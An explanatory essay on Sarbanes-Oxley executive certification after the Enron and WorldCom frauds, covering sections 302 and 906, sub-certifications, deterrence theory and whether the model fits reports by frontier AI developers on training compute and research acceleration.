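# Sarbanes-Oxley executive certification as a precedent for signing off on AI developers' reports

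## Enron, WorldCom and the decision to make executives sign

Executive certification makes a named person answer for a company's report. An officer signs a statement that the report is accurate to that officer's knowledge and that the systems behind it work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002, requires such statements from the chief executive and the finance chief of every company that files periodic reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Periodic reports are the annual Form 10-K and the quarterly Form 10-Q.

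Congress required executives to sign their companies' accounts after several large companies were found to have published false ones. More than twenty years later, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up this requirement as a model for the reports that AI developers make about themselves. Whether it is a good model depends partly on whether signing made company accounts more accurate, and on whether the figures AI developers report are similar enough to company accounts for the same effect to be expected. Researchers have tried to test the effect on company accounts in several ways.

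### The frauds at Enron and WorldCom

Enron, a pipeline and energy-trading company in Houston, was the seventh largest US corporation by revenue. Anderson (2002), in *Enron*, put the company's total assets for 2001 at more than $49 billion. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001.

Much of the trouble lay in special purpose entities, which are separate companies or partnerships that a firm sets up to carry out particular transactions. Accounting rules let a firm keep such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an outside owner controlled the entity, put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets, and kept that equity at risk throughout. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Collapse of Enron* (2005), William Powers, a law school dean who led the Enron board's own inquiry, explained how Enron broke these rules. In 1997 Enron needed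 a new partner for a $500 million investment venture whose debt it was keeping off its books. It helped Michael Kopper, an employee in its finance department, form a partnership named Chewco to buy the old partner's share. Enron and Kopper could not find an outside investor to supply the 3%, so Chewco borrowed almost all of the money. The venture's debt therefore belonged on Enron's balance sheet, but Enron left it off.

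In November 2001 Enron announced a restatement, or correction of its published accounts, covering Chewco and a partnership that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had created. The restatement added between $561 million and $711 million to Enron's reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000, and cut its reported 1999 profit of $893 million by $248 million.

Other entities, the Raptors, hid losses. Enron had booked gains on some volatile investments and did not want to book losses if those investments fell, so it arranged for the Raptors to cover the losses. But the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock, and only Enron had a real economic stake in them, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Powers's committee found that the arrangement inflated profit by roughly $1 billion over the 15 months to September 2001. Powers told senators that more than 70% of the earnings Enron reported for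 that period were not real. Fastow had made at least $30 million from partnerships that did business with Enron.

WorldCom's method was much simpler. The Mississippi telecommunications company paid other carriers to transmit its customers' calls and data, and these "line costs" made up about half of its expenses. A company must deduct ordinary running costs like these from profit straight away. From early 2001, however, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had staff record part of its line costs as assets, as if WorldCom had bought equipment. The Congressional Research Service explained that an asset reduces profit only as it depreciates, so WorldCom could have spread one year's costs over perhaps ten years or longer.

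These transfers turned losses into profits. WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million for the second quarter of 2001. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written by three directors who joined the board after the fraud came out, found that WorldCom would have reported a loss of $401 million if it had not moved $560 million of costs into asset accounts. On 25 June 2002 WorldCom announced that it would restate its accounts by $3.055 billion for 2001 and $797 million for the first quarter of 2002 (WorldCom, 2002). It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. The three directors eventually counted more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries going back to 1999. About $3.3 billion of that came from reserves set aside to pay bills, which WorldCom had earlier drawn down improperly.

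### What the executives said they knew

Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's chief executive for six months until August 2001, testified under oath before a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2002. He said that he had not known of any financing arrangements designed to conceal liabilities or inflate profits, and that the accounts were accurate "as far as I knew". Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts and the auditors), said the committee had relied on management and on Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. "We are not detectives," he wrote. Fastow and three colleagues invoked their right to remain silent, according to PBS NewsHour's *Former Enron CEO Testifies Before House* (2002). Kenneth Lay, Enron's long-serving chairman, did the same in the Senate a few days later.

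Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's former chief executive, made the bluntest plea of ignorance, but he made it at his fraud trial in 2005, too late to have influenced the law. He told the court that he did not know finance and accounting and left money decisions to Sullivan, according to JURIST's *WorldCom’s Ebbers testifies he did not understand accounting, finance* (2005). Sullivan had told the same jury that Ebbers was a detail-oriented manager who understood accounting far better than most chief executives he had met, Fox News reported.

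It was hard to establish from documents what executives had known. Beresford and colleagues had a voicemail from June 2001 in which Sullivan warned Ebbers about "accounting fluff" in the revenue figures, so Ebbers knew about some of the revenue manipulation. For the line costs, which made up most of the fraud, they had no direct evidence that Ebbers knew, only Sullivan's statement that he did. With certification, a chief executive can still claim ignorance, but then has to explain why they signed for the accounts and the systems that produce them.

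Executives could already be convicted under the older law. In May 2006 a jury convicted Skilling on 19 counts and Lay on all six for conduct that predated any certification requirement, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Former Enron Chief Executives Ken Lay, Jeff Skilling* (2006), though this came more than four years after Enron's bankruptcy. The finance chief is one of the two people who must now sign, but at both companies the finance chief was at the centre of the scheme, and Fastow or Sullivan would presumably have signed whatever the law required. If certification could have helped at Enron or WorldCom, it would have been by changing what the chief executive asked, or what people further down were willing to tell him.

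### The order of June 2002 and the Act

The idea of a sworn statement predated WorldCom's announcement. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) traces it to President Bush's 10-point plan for corporate reform and to a speech on 24 May 2002 in which the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, said the agency was considering it. The SEC issued the order on 27 June, two days after WorldCom's announcement.

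The SEC issued Order No. 4-460 under its power to investigate, which allowed it to demand written statements under oath. The order applied to companies with revenue above $1.2 billion in their last fiscal year. *Frequently Asked Questions About Commission Order No. 4-460* (SEC, 2002) gives their number as 947, though an SEC press release (2002) gives 945. The chief executive and the finance chief of each company had to swear either that its recent reports were materially truthful and complete, in wording the SEC supplied, or to the facts that would make such a statement incorrect. Either way, they had to declare whether they had reviewed the statement with the audit committee. The statement covered the latest annual report and the main filings since then, and was due with the first periodic report the company had to file on or after 14 August 2002.

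The SEC left officers very little room in its answers to their questions:

- The duty fell on the two officers, not on the company, and they could not sign jointly.
- An officer who had just taken the job had to make a statement about reports filed under a predecessor, on the basis of his or her own knowledge.
- Any change to the wording, however small, meant that the SEC would treat the statement as an admission that something was wrong and ask for an explanation. A cover letter that tried to qualify the statement had the same effect.
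- The SEC posted every statement on its website and separated those in the exact form from "all others".

The SEC estimated in the order that providing the information would take about 25 hours on average. Nobody can re-examine the accounts of a billion-dollar company in that time, so the officers would have to swear largely to other people's work.

Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022), in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation*, collected statements from 833 of the companies and found that 816 followed the required form exactly. Officers at five companies explained why they could not certify, and the other twelve statements had formal defects, such as a missing signature. Hirtle notes that every company that failed to certify by the August deadline was already in bankruptcy or in well-publicised accounting trouble. This suggests that the order revealed few problems that investors did not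 already know about. It could still have reassured them about the other companies, and researchers have studied share prices to find out whether it did.

President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002, before that first deadline. Sections 302 and 906 extended the order's single round of oaths at the largest companies into a standing duty at all companies that file periodic reports. *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005) compares this with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which Congress passed after Lockheed and other companies had hidden bribes in their books. The 1977 law already required companies to keep accurate records and maintain internal accounting controls. According to the paper, the 2002 act was new in placing the burden of accurate reporting on chief executives personally.

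The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit; Andersen had billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and Fastow partnerships, on top of its audit fees. It required managers to assess their company's internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures meant to keep financial statements reliable, and required the outside auditor to examine that control as well, starting with larger companies in late 2004. It also barred retaliation against employees who report fraud. At WorldCom, people in several accounting groups had known or suspected that the entries were wrong, but few were prepared to risk their jobs by objecting forcefully. Any of these reforms could have made accounts more accurate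 without executive certification, and they reached largely the same companies within a few years of each other. So even if accounts did improve after 2002, we can't conclude from that alone that certification improved them.

### The question for AI developers

The AI companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most compute-intensive models. Recent US laws set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Two figures about these companies matter here: training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and research acceleration, the factor by which using AI speeds up a developer's own AI research. If that factor is two, six months of research with AI would have taken a year without it.

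Outsiders cannot easily check either figure. A cloud provider or chip supplier may know part of what a developer has used, but only the developer has the full record of its training runs and can see how much of its research is done by AI. Governments have begun to require reports from developers, which raises the question Congress faced in 2002 of who should be held responsible for what the reports contain.

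*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) is one proposal for executives to sign off on AI developers' reports. It objects that AI companies report on their own capabilities, safety evaluations and readiness for deployment without independent verification or personal liability for misrepresentation. It recommends four provisions modelled on the Act: personal certification, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls. It compares conditions in the AI industry to those behind the accounting failures, including a shared lack of external verification requirements.

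That last comparison is doubtful. US listed companies already had to have their accounts audited before 2002, and Arthur Andersen audited both Enron and WorldCom. Investigators could also check the accounts against existing rules, such as the 3% test for Chewco or the treatment of line costs as an expense. Certification therefore added to a system that already had auditors and detailed standards, though both had failed badly in these cases. An executive who signed for an AI developer's figures would have much less of either to rely on. This is probably a more serious problem for research acceleration than for training compute, because a developer can count the operations in a training run but can only estimate how long its research would have taken without AI.

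## What a chief executive and a finance chief certify under sections 302 and 906

The chief executive and the finance chief each sign two certifications with each periodic report. The certification under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is about a page long and covers both the report and the controls behind it. The SEC enforces it through civil securities law. The certification under section 906 is a short statement about the report alone, and an officer who signs it knowing that the report is wrong commits a federal crime.

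Section 302, in the U.S. Code, lists what the officers must certify and gave the SEC 30 days to write the rules. The SEC turned the list into a standard form, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). Officers must use its exact wording, as they had to under the order of June 2002. The chief executive and finance chief in office on the day of filing must each sign a separate copy. Neither may have someone else sign under a power of attorney, according to the eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, the government's online edition of the rule.

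US companies currently certify four times a year, for three quarterly reports and one annual report. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting them file half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers* explains that both certifications would apply to the half-yearly reports too, so a company that switched would certify twice a year. The plan was still a proposal in late November.

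### What the officers certify about the report

The form begins with a statement that the officer has reviewed the report, but it doesn't define a review. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies, advises officers to read and understand the whole filing and to be able to give a basis for believing each statement in it. It also suggests asking who verified each statement and whether anything is missing. This is lawyers' advice, not a legal test. Even an officer who follows it can't tell from reading a report whether its figures match the company's books, so the statement about reviewing gives investors little assurance on its own.

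The officer then certifies, "based on my knowledge", that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out no material fact needed to keep readers from being misled. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) notes that this mirrors the existing standard for company filings, and that the two officers could already be liable for false statements in reports they had signed.

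The no-untruth statement covers the whole report, including text unrelated to accounting, such as an annual report's descriptions of the company's business, legal disputes and risks. It refers to "this report", while a separate statement about fair presentation refers only to the financial statements and other financial information. There would be little reason to have two statements if both were about the accounts. The SEC also concluded that Congress wanted senior officers to certify that the required non-financial information was in the report. So if a drug company's annual report falsely stated that a regulator had approved a new drug, the certification would cover that sentence even if every figure in the accounts were right. Likewise, if a listed AI developer put its training compute in an annual report, two officers would be certifying it.

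Officers certify only periodic reports and amendments to them. Companies announce a lot of important news between those reports on Form 8-K, which nobody has to certify.

In the fair-presentation statement, the officer certifies, again based on his or her knowledge, that the financial information fairly presents the company's financial condition, results and cash flows in all material respects. The SEC's own draft rule of June 2002 had no such statement, and Congress added it. Congress did not mention cash flows, which the SEC then added. The statement also goes further than compliance with generally accepted accounting principles, the US accounting standards. In the SEC's view, a company presents its finances fairly only if it also:

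- chooses accounting policies that suit its circumstances,
- gives information that reasonably reflects the underlying transactions, and
- adds whatever else investors need for a materially complete picture.

On this view, an officer could not defend misleading accounts by showing that each entry followed a rule.

The words "based on my knowledge" let the head of a large company sign honestly for other people's work. They also mean that the signature doesn't guarantee the report is accurate, and that an officer who knows very little can sign truthfully. Jeffrey Skilling's "as far as I knew" was more or less what this part of the form requires. The SEC wrote that the qualifier was not meant to change officers' existing duties, so an officer who already had a duty to investigate something still has it. But if the form had ended here, it would have done little about executives who prefer not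 to know.

### What the officers certify about the controls

The rest of the form deals with that problem and omits the words "based on my knowledge". The officers certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, and that they designed them or had them designed under their supervision. They also certify that they have evaluated whether the controls over disclosure work and have put their conclusions in the report. Finally, they certify that the report discloses any recent change that has materially affected the controls over financial reporting, or probably will.

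Section 302 refers to "internal controls", which the SEC divided into two overlapping sets. Disclosure controls are procedures for getting the officers the information a report must contain, financial or not, in time for them to decide what to disclose. Internal control over financial reporting concerns only the financial statements. It includes keeping accurate records of transactions, making sure managers have authorised the company's spending, and preventing or catching any misuse of assets large enough to affect the accounts.

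Many commenters on the SEC's draft rules said they could not tell disclosure controls from internal control over financial reporting. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003) responded with the example of a company that requires two signatures on its cheques. This requirement protects the company's money, so it is part of internal control over financial reporting, but the company may reasonably decide that it isn't a disclosure control. A procedure for telling head office about a cyberattack would be only a disclosure control, because the company might have to disclose the attack even if it had no effect on the accounts. Procedures for correctly recording sales and costs belong to both.

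The distinction affects how often the controls are checks and who checks them. Management must evaluate disclosure controls every quarter. The SEC had also wanted a full quarterly evaluation of internal control over financial reporting, but 21 of the 25 commenters on this were opposed, many because of the cost. The SEC settled for a full evaluation once a year and a quarterly review of material changes. The outside auditor's examination under section 404 of the Act does not cover disclosure controls that deal only with non-financial information. One reason the SEC gave for this limit was that accountants had not traditionally tested controls outside financial reporting. Controls over a figure for training compute would probably fall outside the audit, so the officers would be certifying a process that no auditor had to test.

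At the end of the form, the officers certify that they have told the company's auditors and the board's audit committee about every significant deficiency and material weakness in internal control over financial reporting that is reasonably likely to affect the company's financial information. A material weakness is a control flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement could occur and go undetected, and a significant deficiency is a less serious flaw. The officers also certify that they have reported any fraud, however small, by management or by other employees with a significant role in those controls. Small frauds presumably count because someone who fakes a small expense claim may also be approving large entries. An audit committee that relies on management and the auditor, as Enron's did, now at least has management's certification that both it and the auditor have been told of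 these problems.

Unlike the statements about accuracy, these certify the process that produced a figure. A good process can still produce a wrong figure, and executives who sign the form claim only "reasonable assurance" for internal control over financial reporting. A figure can also be right by luck, despite a bad process or none at all. The SEC noted in 2002 that it could act against a company for failing to maintain adequate disclosure procedures even if nothing in its reports had turned out to be wrong.

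The two kinds of statement work better together than either would alone. An executive who avoids learning about problems can honestly sign that the report is accurate as far as he or she knows. The same executive would find it much harder to sign the statements about controls honestly, because one of them describes a system for making sure that material information reaches the people who sign. Executives know whether they have evaluated the controls, even though they may not know what a division did with its costs.

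The officers of a new company may leave out the words that make them responsible for internal control over financial reporting until the company becomes subject to the rules on that control. They still certify the disclosure controls.

### The criminal certification under section 906

The certification under section 906, in the U.S. Code's title on crimes, is much shorter. The chief executive and the finance chief certify that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and that the information in it fairly presents the company's financial condition and results in all material respects. The certification does not mention controls. It also has no knowledge qualifier, so the officers vouch for the report outright. What they knew matters only for the penalty:

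- An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both.
- An officer who does this "willfully" faces a fine of up to $5 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both.

The difference between these two offences is unclear. Both require that the officer knew the report was deficient, so carelessness is not enough. Section 906 does not define "willfully", but courts applying other criminal laws have often taken it to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Few executives who knowingly certified a false report could plausibly claim not to have known it was unlawful, so few cases may fall under the lesser offence alone.

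Section 302 has no penalty of its own, but according to the SEC, an officer who signs a false certification under it risks an SEC action for violating the reporting requirements and fraud suits from both the SEC and investors. Zito's *SOX 302 Certifications*, a lawyer's review of the first five years of cases, explains that the SEC can also use the false certification as evidence that the officer is unfit to serve, which can lead to a ban from running any public company.

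| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole periodic report, financial and non-financial, and the controls behind it | Periodic reports that contain financial statements: compliance with the reporting requirements, and fair presentation |
| Mental state | The officer's own knowledge, for the statements about accuracy; no such qualifier for the statements about controls | Knowing, or knowing and wilful |
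| Enforcer | SEC; investors can also sue for fraud | Department of Justice |
| Penalty | None in the section itself; civil penalties, court orders and bans under other securities laws | Knowing: up to $1 million and 10 years. Wilful: up to $5 million and 20 years |
| Signature | One certification per officer, in fixed wording | One joint certification is enough |

At first, companies delivered their section 906 certifications in at least five ways, and some sent them to the SEC as private letters. In 2003, after discussions with the Department of Justice, the SEC required companies to attach them to the public report. Companies must also keep a signed original for five years, which the SEC said would help preserve evidence for any prosecution.

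The SEC was more lenient on civil liability. Companies "furnish" these certifications rather than "file" them, so investors cannot sue over them under the 1934 Act's provision on false statements in filed documents.

The scope of section 906 was also unclear at first. In April 2003 Senator Joseph Biden argued in a statement in the Congressional Record that the section should apply to any financial statement a listed company files, including those on Form 8-K. The SEC was concerned that this might discourage companies from disclosing information between periodic reports, and its rule required the certification only for periodic reports.

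### Sub-certifications and disclosure committees

Neither officer can know first-hand what happened in every division, so many companies use sub-certifications, in which lower-level managers sign for their own parts of the business. The chief executive and finance chief rely on these when they sign for the whole company. No law requires sub-certifications. Zito describes them as an invention of lawyers, accountants and consultants, and wrote in 2007 that they were becoming more detailed and complex every year.

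The SEC let each company choose how to gather and check the information, because it expected companies to develop procedures that suited their business. It recommended that each company set up a disclosure committee to decide what is material and what the company has to disclose. It suggested that the committee could include the controller (who runs the accounting department), the general counsel, the heads of risk management and investor relations, and people from the business units. The committee reports to senior management, including the two officers who sign.

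In a company that uses both sub-certifications and a disclosure committee, the process might run as follows. After the quarter ends, each division's manager signs a sub-certification and lists any problems. The accounting department combines the divisions' figures, and the disclosure committee compares the draft report with what the divisions reported. If a division has reported a dispute with a large customer, for example, the committee decides whether investors need to know about it. The committee takes the draft and any open questions to the chief executive and the finance chief, who ask their own questions before they sign.

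How much a sub-certification helps depends largely on its wording. FindLaw recommends that companies fit each one to what the signer knows, and suggests that specific facts may be more useful than general conclusions. A manager can check the statement "my division recorded no repair costs as equipment this quarter" before signing it, and an auditor can check it afterwards, whereas "my division's accounts are accurate" is an opinion about a large number of entries.

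The guide warns that if enough people sign sub-certifications, nobody may know who is responsible. Zito doubted that a chief executive could escape liability for a restatement simply by relying on sub-certifications. He found no case in which the SEC had treated an inaccurate sub-certification as itself a violation of section 302.

Sub-certifications also fail as a check if the people who sign them are running the scheme. Zito gives the example of Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company. The SEC alleged that its senior executives had exploited a loophole in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to meet an earnings target without telling investors. Every executive the SEC charged had signed sub-certifications, but they were also the people mainly responsible for the company's financial reporting. WorldCom would have had a similar problem, because its accounting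 staff would have given their assurances to the finance chief who was directing the false entries. A company needs some route to the chief executive or the audit committee that does not pass through the finance chief.

### An invented example: repairs booked as equipment

Suppose that a listed manufacturer really made a pre-tax profit of $60 million last quarter. A division manager who was about to miss a profit target booked $40 million of repairs as new equipment, much as WorldCom did with its line costs. The company spreads the cost of equipment over ten years, which comes to $1 million a quarter for the repairs. It therefore deducts $1 million from the quarter's profit instead of $40 million, and reports a profit of $99 million. Its cash flow from operations also looks $40 million better than it was, because the spending is counted as investment. The text of the quarterly report attributes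 the rise in profit to lower spending on repairs.

The manager signs a sub-certification that the division has recorded its costs correctly. The chief executive and the finance chief have a working system of controls and have evaluated it, but they have heard nothing about the repairs, and they sign both certifications.

The manager's sub-certification is a lie, and the report is false in both its figures and its explanation of them. The two officers were honestly mistaken about the company, but their section 302 statements about accuracy are not false, because each officer certified only that the report was accurate as far as he or she knew.

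Their statements about the controls are also true, if they really did the work. They may have been wrong to conclude that the controls were effective, but one successful deception does not prove it. They reported no fraud to the auditors because their evaluation had found none, and the form requires them to report "based on our most recent evaluation". Their section 906 certifications were untrue, since that certification has no knowledge qualifier, but neither officer committed a crime, because neither knew the certification was untrue. If the finance chief had known about the deception, his certifications would have been knowingly false, while the chief executive's would still have been only mistaken.

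The officers could still lose money under section 304 of the Act. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonuses they received and any profits they made from selling the company's shares in the 12 months after the false report came out. The U.S. Code does not specify that the misconduct must be their own, and the duty to repay does not depend on what they certified. The division manager can't violate section 302 directly, because only the two top officers certify under it. But the SEC could charge the manager with fraud, or with aiding and abetting the company's reporting violations, as it did with the Tenet executives.

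Suppose an accountant at one of the division's plants had emailed the chief executive before she signed, explaining that the spending recorded as new equipment was really for repairs, and she had read the email and done nothing. Her liability would then depend largely on what she believed.

If she believed the accountant, her statements about accuracy were false, and she could face up to 10 years in prison under section 906, or up to 20 if the court found she acted wilfully. Her statement about flaws and fraud was also false, because she knew of a fraud involving management and did not tell the auditors or the audit committee. If she thought the accountant was mistaken, the criminal case against her would be much weaker, because prosecutors would have to prove that she knew the report was wrong, and the email proves only that someone told her it was.

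Investors suing for fraud have less to prove, because severe recklessness is enough. In a 2006 suit against NDC Health, a federal appeals court held that a certification counts as evidence of fraud only if the person who signed it had reason to know, or should have suspected, from glaring irregularities or other "red flags" that the accounts were wrong. An email that identified $40 million of false entries would very probably be a red flag. The court worried that without this condition, every accounting error at a listed company would look like fraud.

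In the last variant, the accountant noticed the entries but had nobody to tell. The company has no disclosure committee, no sub-certifications and no way to raise doubts about the accounts above the division manager. The executives have never evaluated their controls. The chief executive again knows nothing about the repairs, so she can still say that the profit figure was right as far as she knew. But her statements about the controls are false, and would be even if the division's books were perfect. She certified that she had designed procedures to bring material information to her, or supervised their design, and that she had evaluated them, when she knew she had done neither.

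This may also make her statement about the report's accuracy false. Every periodic report has to include the officers' conclusions about whether the disclosure controls work. She knew that no evaluation supported her conclusion, so she knew that at least one statement in the report was untrue. If that statement was material, her certification that the report contained no untrue material statements was also false. A prosecutor could try the same argument under section 906, but it would be a much harder case than one against a chief executive who knew of $39 million in false profit.

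Investors would also have trouble suing such an executive. In a 2006 suit against Watchguard, investors made a similar argument, that Congress had passed the Act to stop executives from using deliberate ignorance as a defense. The judge agreed that certification made it somewhat more reasonable to infer that such an executive was being deliberately reckless. Zito reports that he still dismissed the suit because investors have to start with facts that strongly suggest knowledge or deliberate recklessness, and a certification alone does not. That leaves the SEC, which can act over the missing procedures themselves.

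## Why signing might change behaviour: theory, experiments and surveys

A required signature could make a report more accurate in at least four ways. It could raise the penalty an executive expects for lying, push executives to look into problems they would rather not know about, let honest companies set themselves apart, or remind the signer of a duty. Certification should help most with honest mistakes if it works by making executives ask more questions, but it should do nothing about them if it works only through the threat of prison.

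### Raising the expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968, and Perino (2002), in *Enron's Legislative Aftermath*, applied it to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An executive weighs what a lie would bring against what a conviction would cost. If he is neutral about risk, he will be better off telling the truth when

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the authorities catch and convict him, F is the penalty (including prison and disgrace) expressed in money, and G is the gain from misreporting. The gain includes whatever he would have lost by telling the truth. As Perino points out, an executive who reports honestly may miss a profit forecast and lose pay, reputation or the job.

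Suppose a chief executive would gain $2 million in bonus and share sales by reporting a false profit figure. If he would pay $10 million to avoid a conviction, and the chance of one is 10%, the expected penalty is $1 million, which is less than he would gain by lying. If a new law raised the chance of conviction to 20%, the expected penalty would equal the gain, and any higher chance would deter him.

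Doubling the maximum sentence would probably do less. Much of the damage from a conviction comes from disgrace and the end of a career, and even a short sentence brings both. If the longer sentence raised F from $10 million to only $14 million, the expected penalty would be $1.4 million, still less than the gain from lying. Perino makes a similar calculation in years, showing that with a 10% chance of conviction, raising the maximum from 10 years to 20 adds at most one year to the expected sentence. He also cites a review of crime research in which some studies found no statistically significant effect from harsher punishment.

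Perino thought section 906 added little to either the likely punishment or the chance of conviction. Knowingly false filings and knowingly false statements to the federal government were already crimes. Maximum sentences also matter less than they seem, because federal sentencing guidelines tie the sentence for fraud mainly to the financial harm, and a prosecutor who wants a longer sentence can charge several counts. Proving criminal intent has always been the hard part of a complex fraud case, and section 906 did not make it easier.

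This argument is convincing about the size of the penalty, but certification could still raise the chance of conviction. The procedures companies set up to comply with section 302 leave a record of what officers were told. A prosecutor could use a sub-certification that listed a problem, or the minutes of a disclosure committee, to prove what a chief executive knew.

Experience with the 1977 foreign bribery law suggests that a duty on the company alone is a weak deterrent. Lacey and colleagues trace two bribery episodes at Lockheed, from 1986 to 1992 and in 1995, after the law had begun requiring accurate books. One company is limited evidence, and the episodes can't show that a personal signature would have worked better. Legal scholars disagreed from the start about whether certification would help. Fairfax (2002), in *Form over Substance?*, suggested that it might be only a symbol of accountability,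 while Brickey (2003), in *From Enron to Worldcom and Beyond*, argued that Sarbanes-Oxley's criminal provisions made significant progress against corporate silence.

### Making executives find out

The threat of prison under section 906 deters only an officer who knows the report is false. To influence officers who don't know, the law has to make not asking riskier than asking. A rule that punishes only those who know can instead discourage asking, because an executive who asks and gets a bad answer can no longer sign honestly. Section 302 counters this incentive by requiring officers to make statements about controls.

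Cooley's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes an SEC complaint that shows how little room the rules leave executives to plead ignorance. The complaint alleges that the chief executive of a company called CKP signed a report and its certification without reading either, relying on a director's word that they were accurate, even though the auditors had warned him about the misstatements earlier the same day. The SEC treated his failure to read the documents or make any inquiry as a breach of the duties that certification imposed on him.

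This explanation holds only if executives can get the information without unreasonable expense or effort. If it is right, companies' reporting should look worse before it looks better. Executives who start asking questions would uncover old errors, so companies would report more control weaknesses and restate their accounts more often, at least for a while. A rise in restatements after 2002 could therefore mean that certification was working.

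### Setting honest companies apart and reminding signers

A signature gives investors information about a company if a liar risks more by signing than an honest executive does, and if investors can see who has refused. The order of June 2002 met the second condition because the SEC published the statements. But nearly all the officers signed in the required form, so a signature did little to distinguish one company from another, although a refusal may reveal a lot. If investors learned from the certifications, share prices should have moved when a company's officers first signed or failed to sign, and much less with each later certification.

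The reminder explanation doesn't depend on a threat. It assumes that most people want to be honest and cheat mainly when they aren't thinking about honesty. It predicts an effect even where nobody could detect a lie, but mostly on small temptations, so a line above the signature would hardly have stopped Andrew Fastow's fraud at Enron. The effect might also wear off for an executive who signs the same words every quarter.

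### How certification could backfire

Executives who must sign a report might demand more checks than it is worth, and the burden might also drive some of them away. In *Left Behind After Sarbanes-Oxley*, Lerner and Yahya give the example of an offence that carries a $10,000 fine. The authorities detect one in ten violations and convict in one in ten of those cases, so the expected fine is $100, while complying costs $200. An executive who treats the law as one more business cost will break it, while a law-abiding one pays the $200 and earns a lower return. They argue that as the burden grows, law-abiding executives leave for private companies and the calculating ones stay.

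The $200 check in the example may still be worth its cost. The expected fine is low because enforcement is weak, and the harm to investors may be much larger. If a false report would cost investors $50,000 and the check lowers the chance of one by a percentage point, the check saves them $500 on average.

Lerner and Yahya's evidence that executives are leaving is also thin. They quote the finance chief of Outback Steakhouse, who complained about regulation when he resigned in 2005. They also cite a 2007 survey in which three-quarters of fraud examiners thought fraud had become more common since the Act, and only 3% thought it less common. Fraud examiners see the frauds that come to light, so they would get the same impression if companies had become better at finding fraud.

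Officers might also push blame down the company by collecting sub-certifications and treating them as protection. But they still certify that they have evaluated the controls, and in the CKP complaint the SEC did not accept a colleague's assurance as a substitute for reading the report. This answer is weaker if the officers collected sub-certifications carefully and a manager lied to them, though in that case much of the blame does belong lower in the company.

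Executives could also make reports vaguer, because a prosecutor can more easily disprove "repairs cost $12 million" than "repair costs were in line with our plans". They have limited room to do this in the financial statements, because accounting standards require figures under set headings and section 302 also covers omissions that would mislead investors. These limits are weaker for the text around the accounts and for figures that have no standard definition.

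Finally, executives might protect their own wealth instead of improving the report. Engebretson and Meier (2011), in *The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley*, mention asset protection trusts and moving assets into someone else's name. Both reduce F in the formula, but neither shortens a prison sentence, so they weaken the civil penalties more than the criminal ones.

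### Should reckless certification be a crime?

In criminal law, a person is broadly reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without good reason. If the chief executive in the repairs example thought the accountant's email was mistaken and signed without checking, she would probably not be guilty under Section 906, but she might be guilty under a law against reckless certification.

The law review comment *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2003) called sections 302 and 906 redundant and confusing, and proposed a single certification with criminal penalties for recklessness. It argued that this would make company information more accurate and cheaper to obtain overall.

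The proposal would raise the chance of conviction, which the earlier example suggested matters more than the length of the sentence. Suppose the authorities detect 40% of false reports and can prove knowledge in a quarter of those cases, so p is 10%. If they could prove recklessness in half of those cases, p would rise to 20%. The expected penalty in the earlier example would then double to $2 million with no change in the sentence. Executives would also have a stronger reason to follow up a warning, because ignoring it could itself be a crime.

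Peter Henning, a law professor, proposed a broader crime of reckless corporate decision-making in response to the lack of prosecutions of Wall Street executives after the 2008 financial crisis. His proposal, described in Corporate Crime Reporter's *A Recklessness Standard for Corporate Executive Wrongdoing*, was partly modelled on a British law under which bankers can be punished if their reckless decisions bring down a bank. He rejected strict liability, meaning conviction without proof of a guilty mind, for business decisions because, he said, executives who were liable for any failure would protect themselves best by taking no risks. A law limited to reckless certification would discourage risk-taking less than Henning's, because an executive could still take a risk on a new product as long as the company reported the results honestly.

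Lerner and Yahya want the law to keep a strong intent requirement because it protects people who try to comply. They compare executives to drivers. If an insurer can't tell careful drivers from careless ones and charges them all the same, the careful ones leave. One of their examples is Alfred Taylor, a chemical plant manager who warned his superiors about operational problems and eventually resigned in protest. Prosecutors used his protests as evidence that he knew about the plant's illegal discharges, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison.

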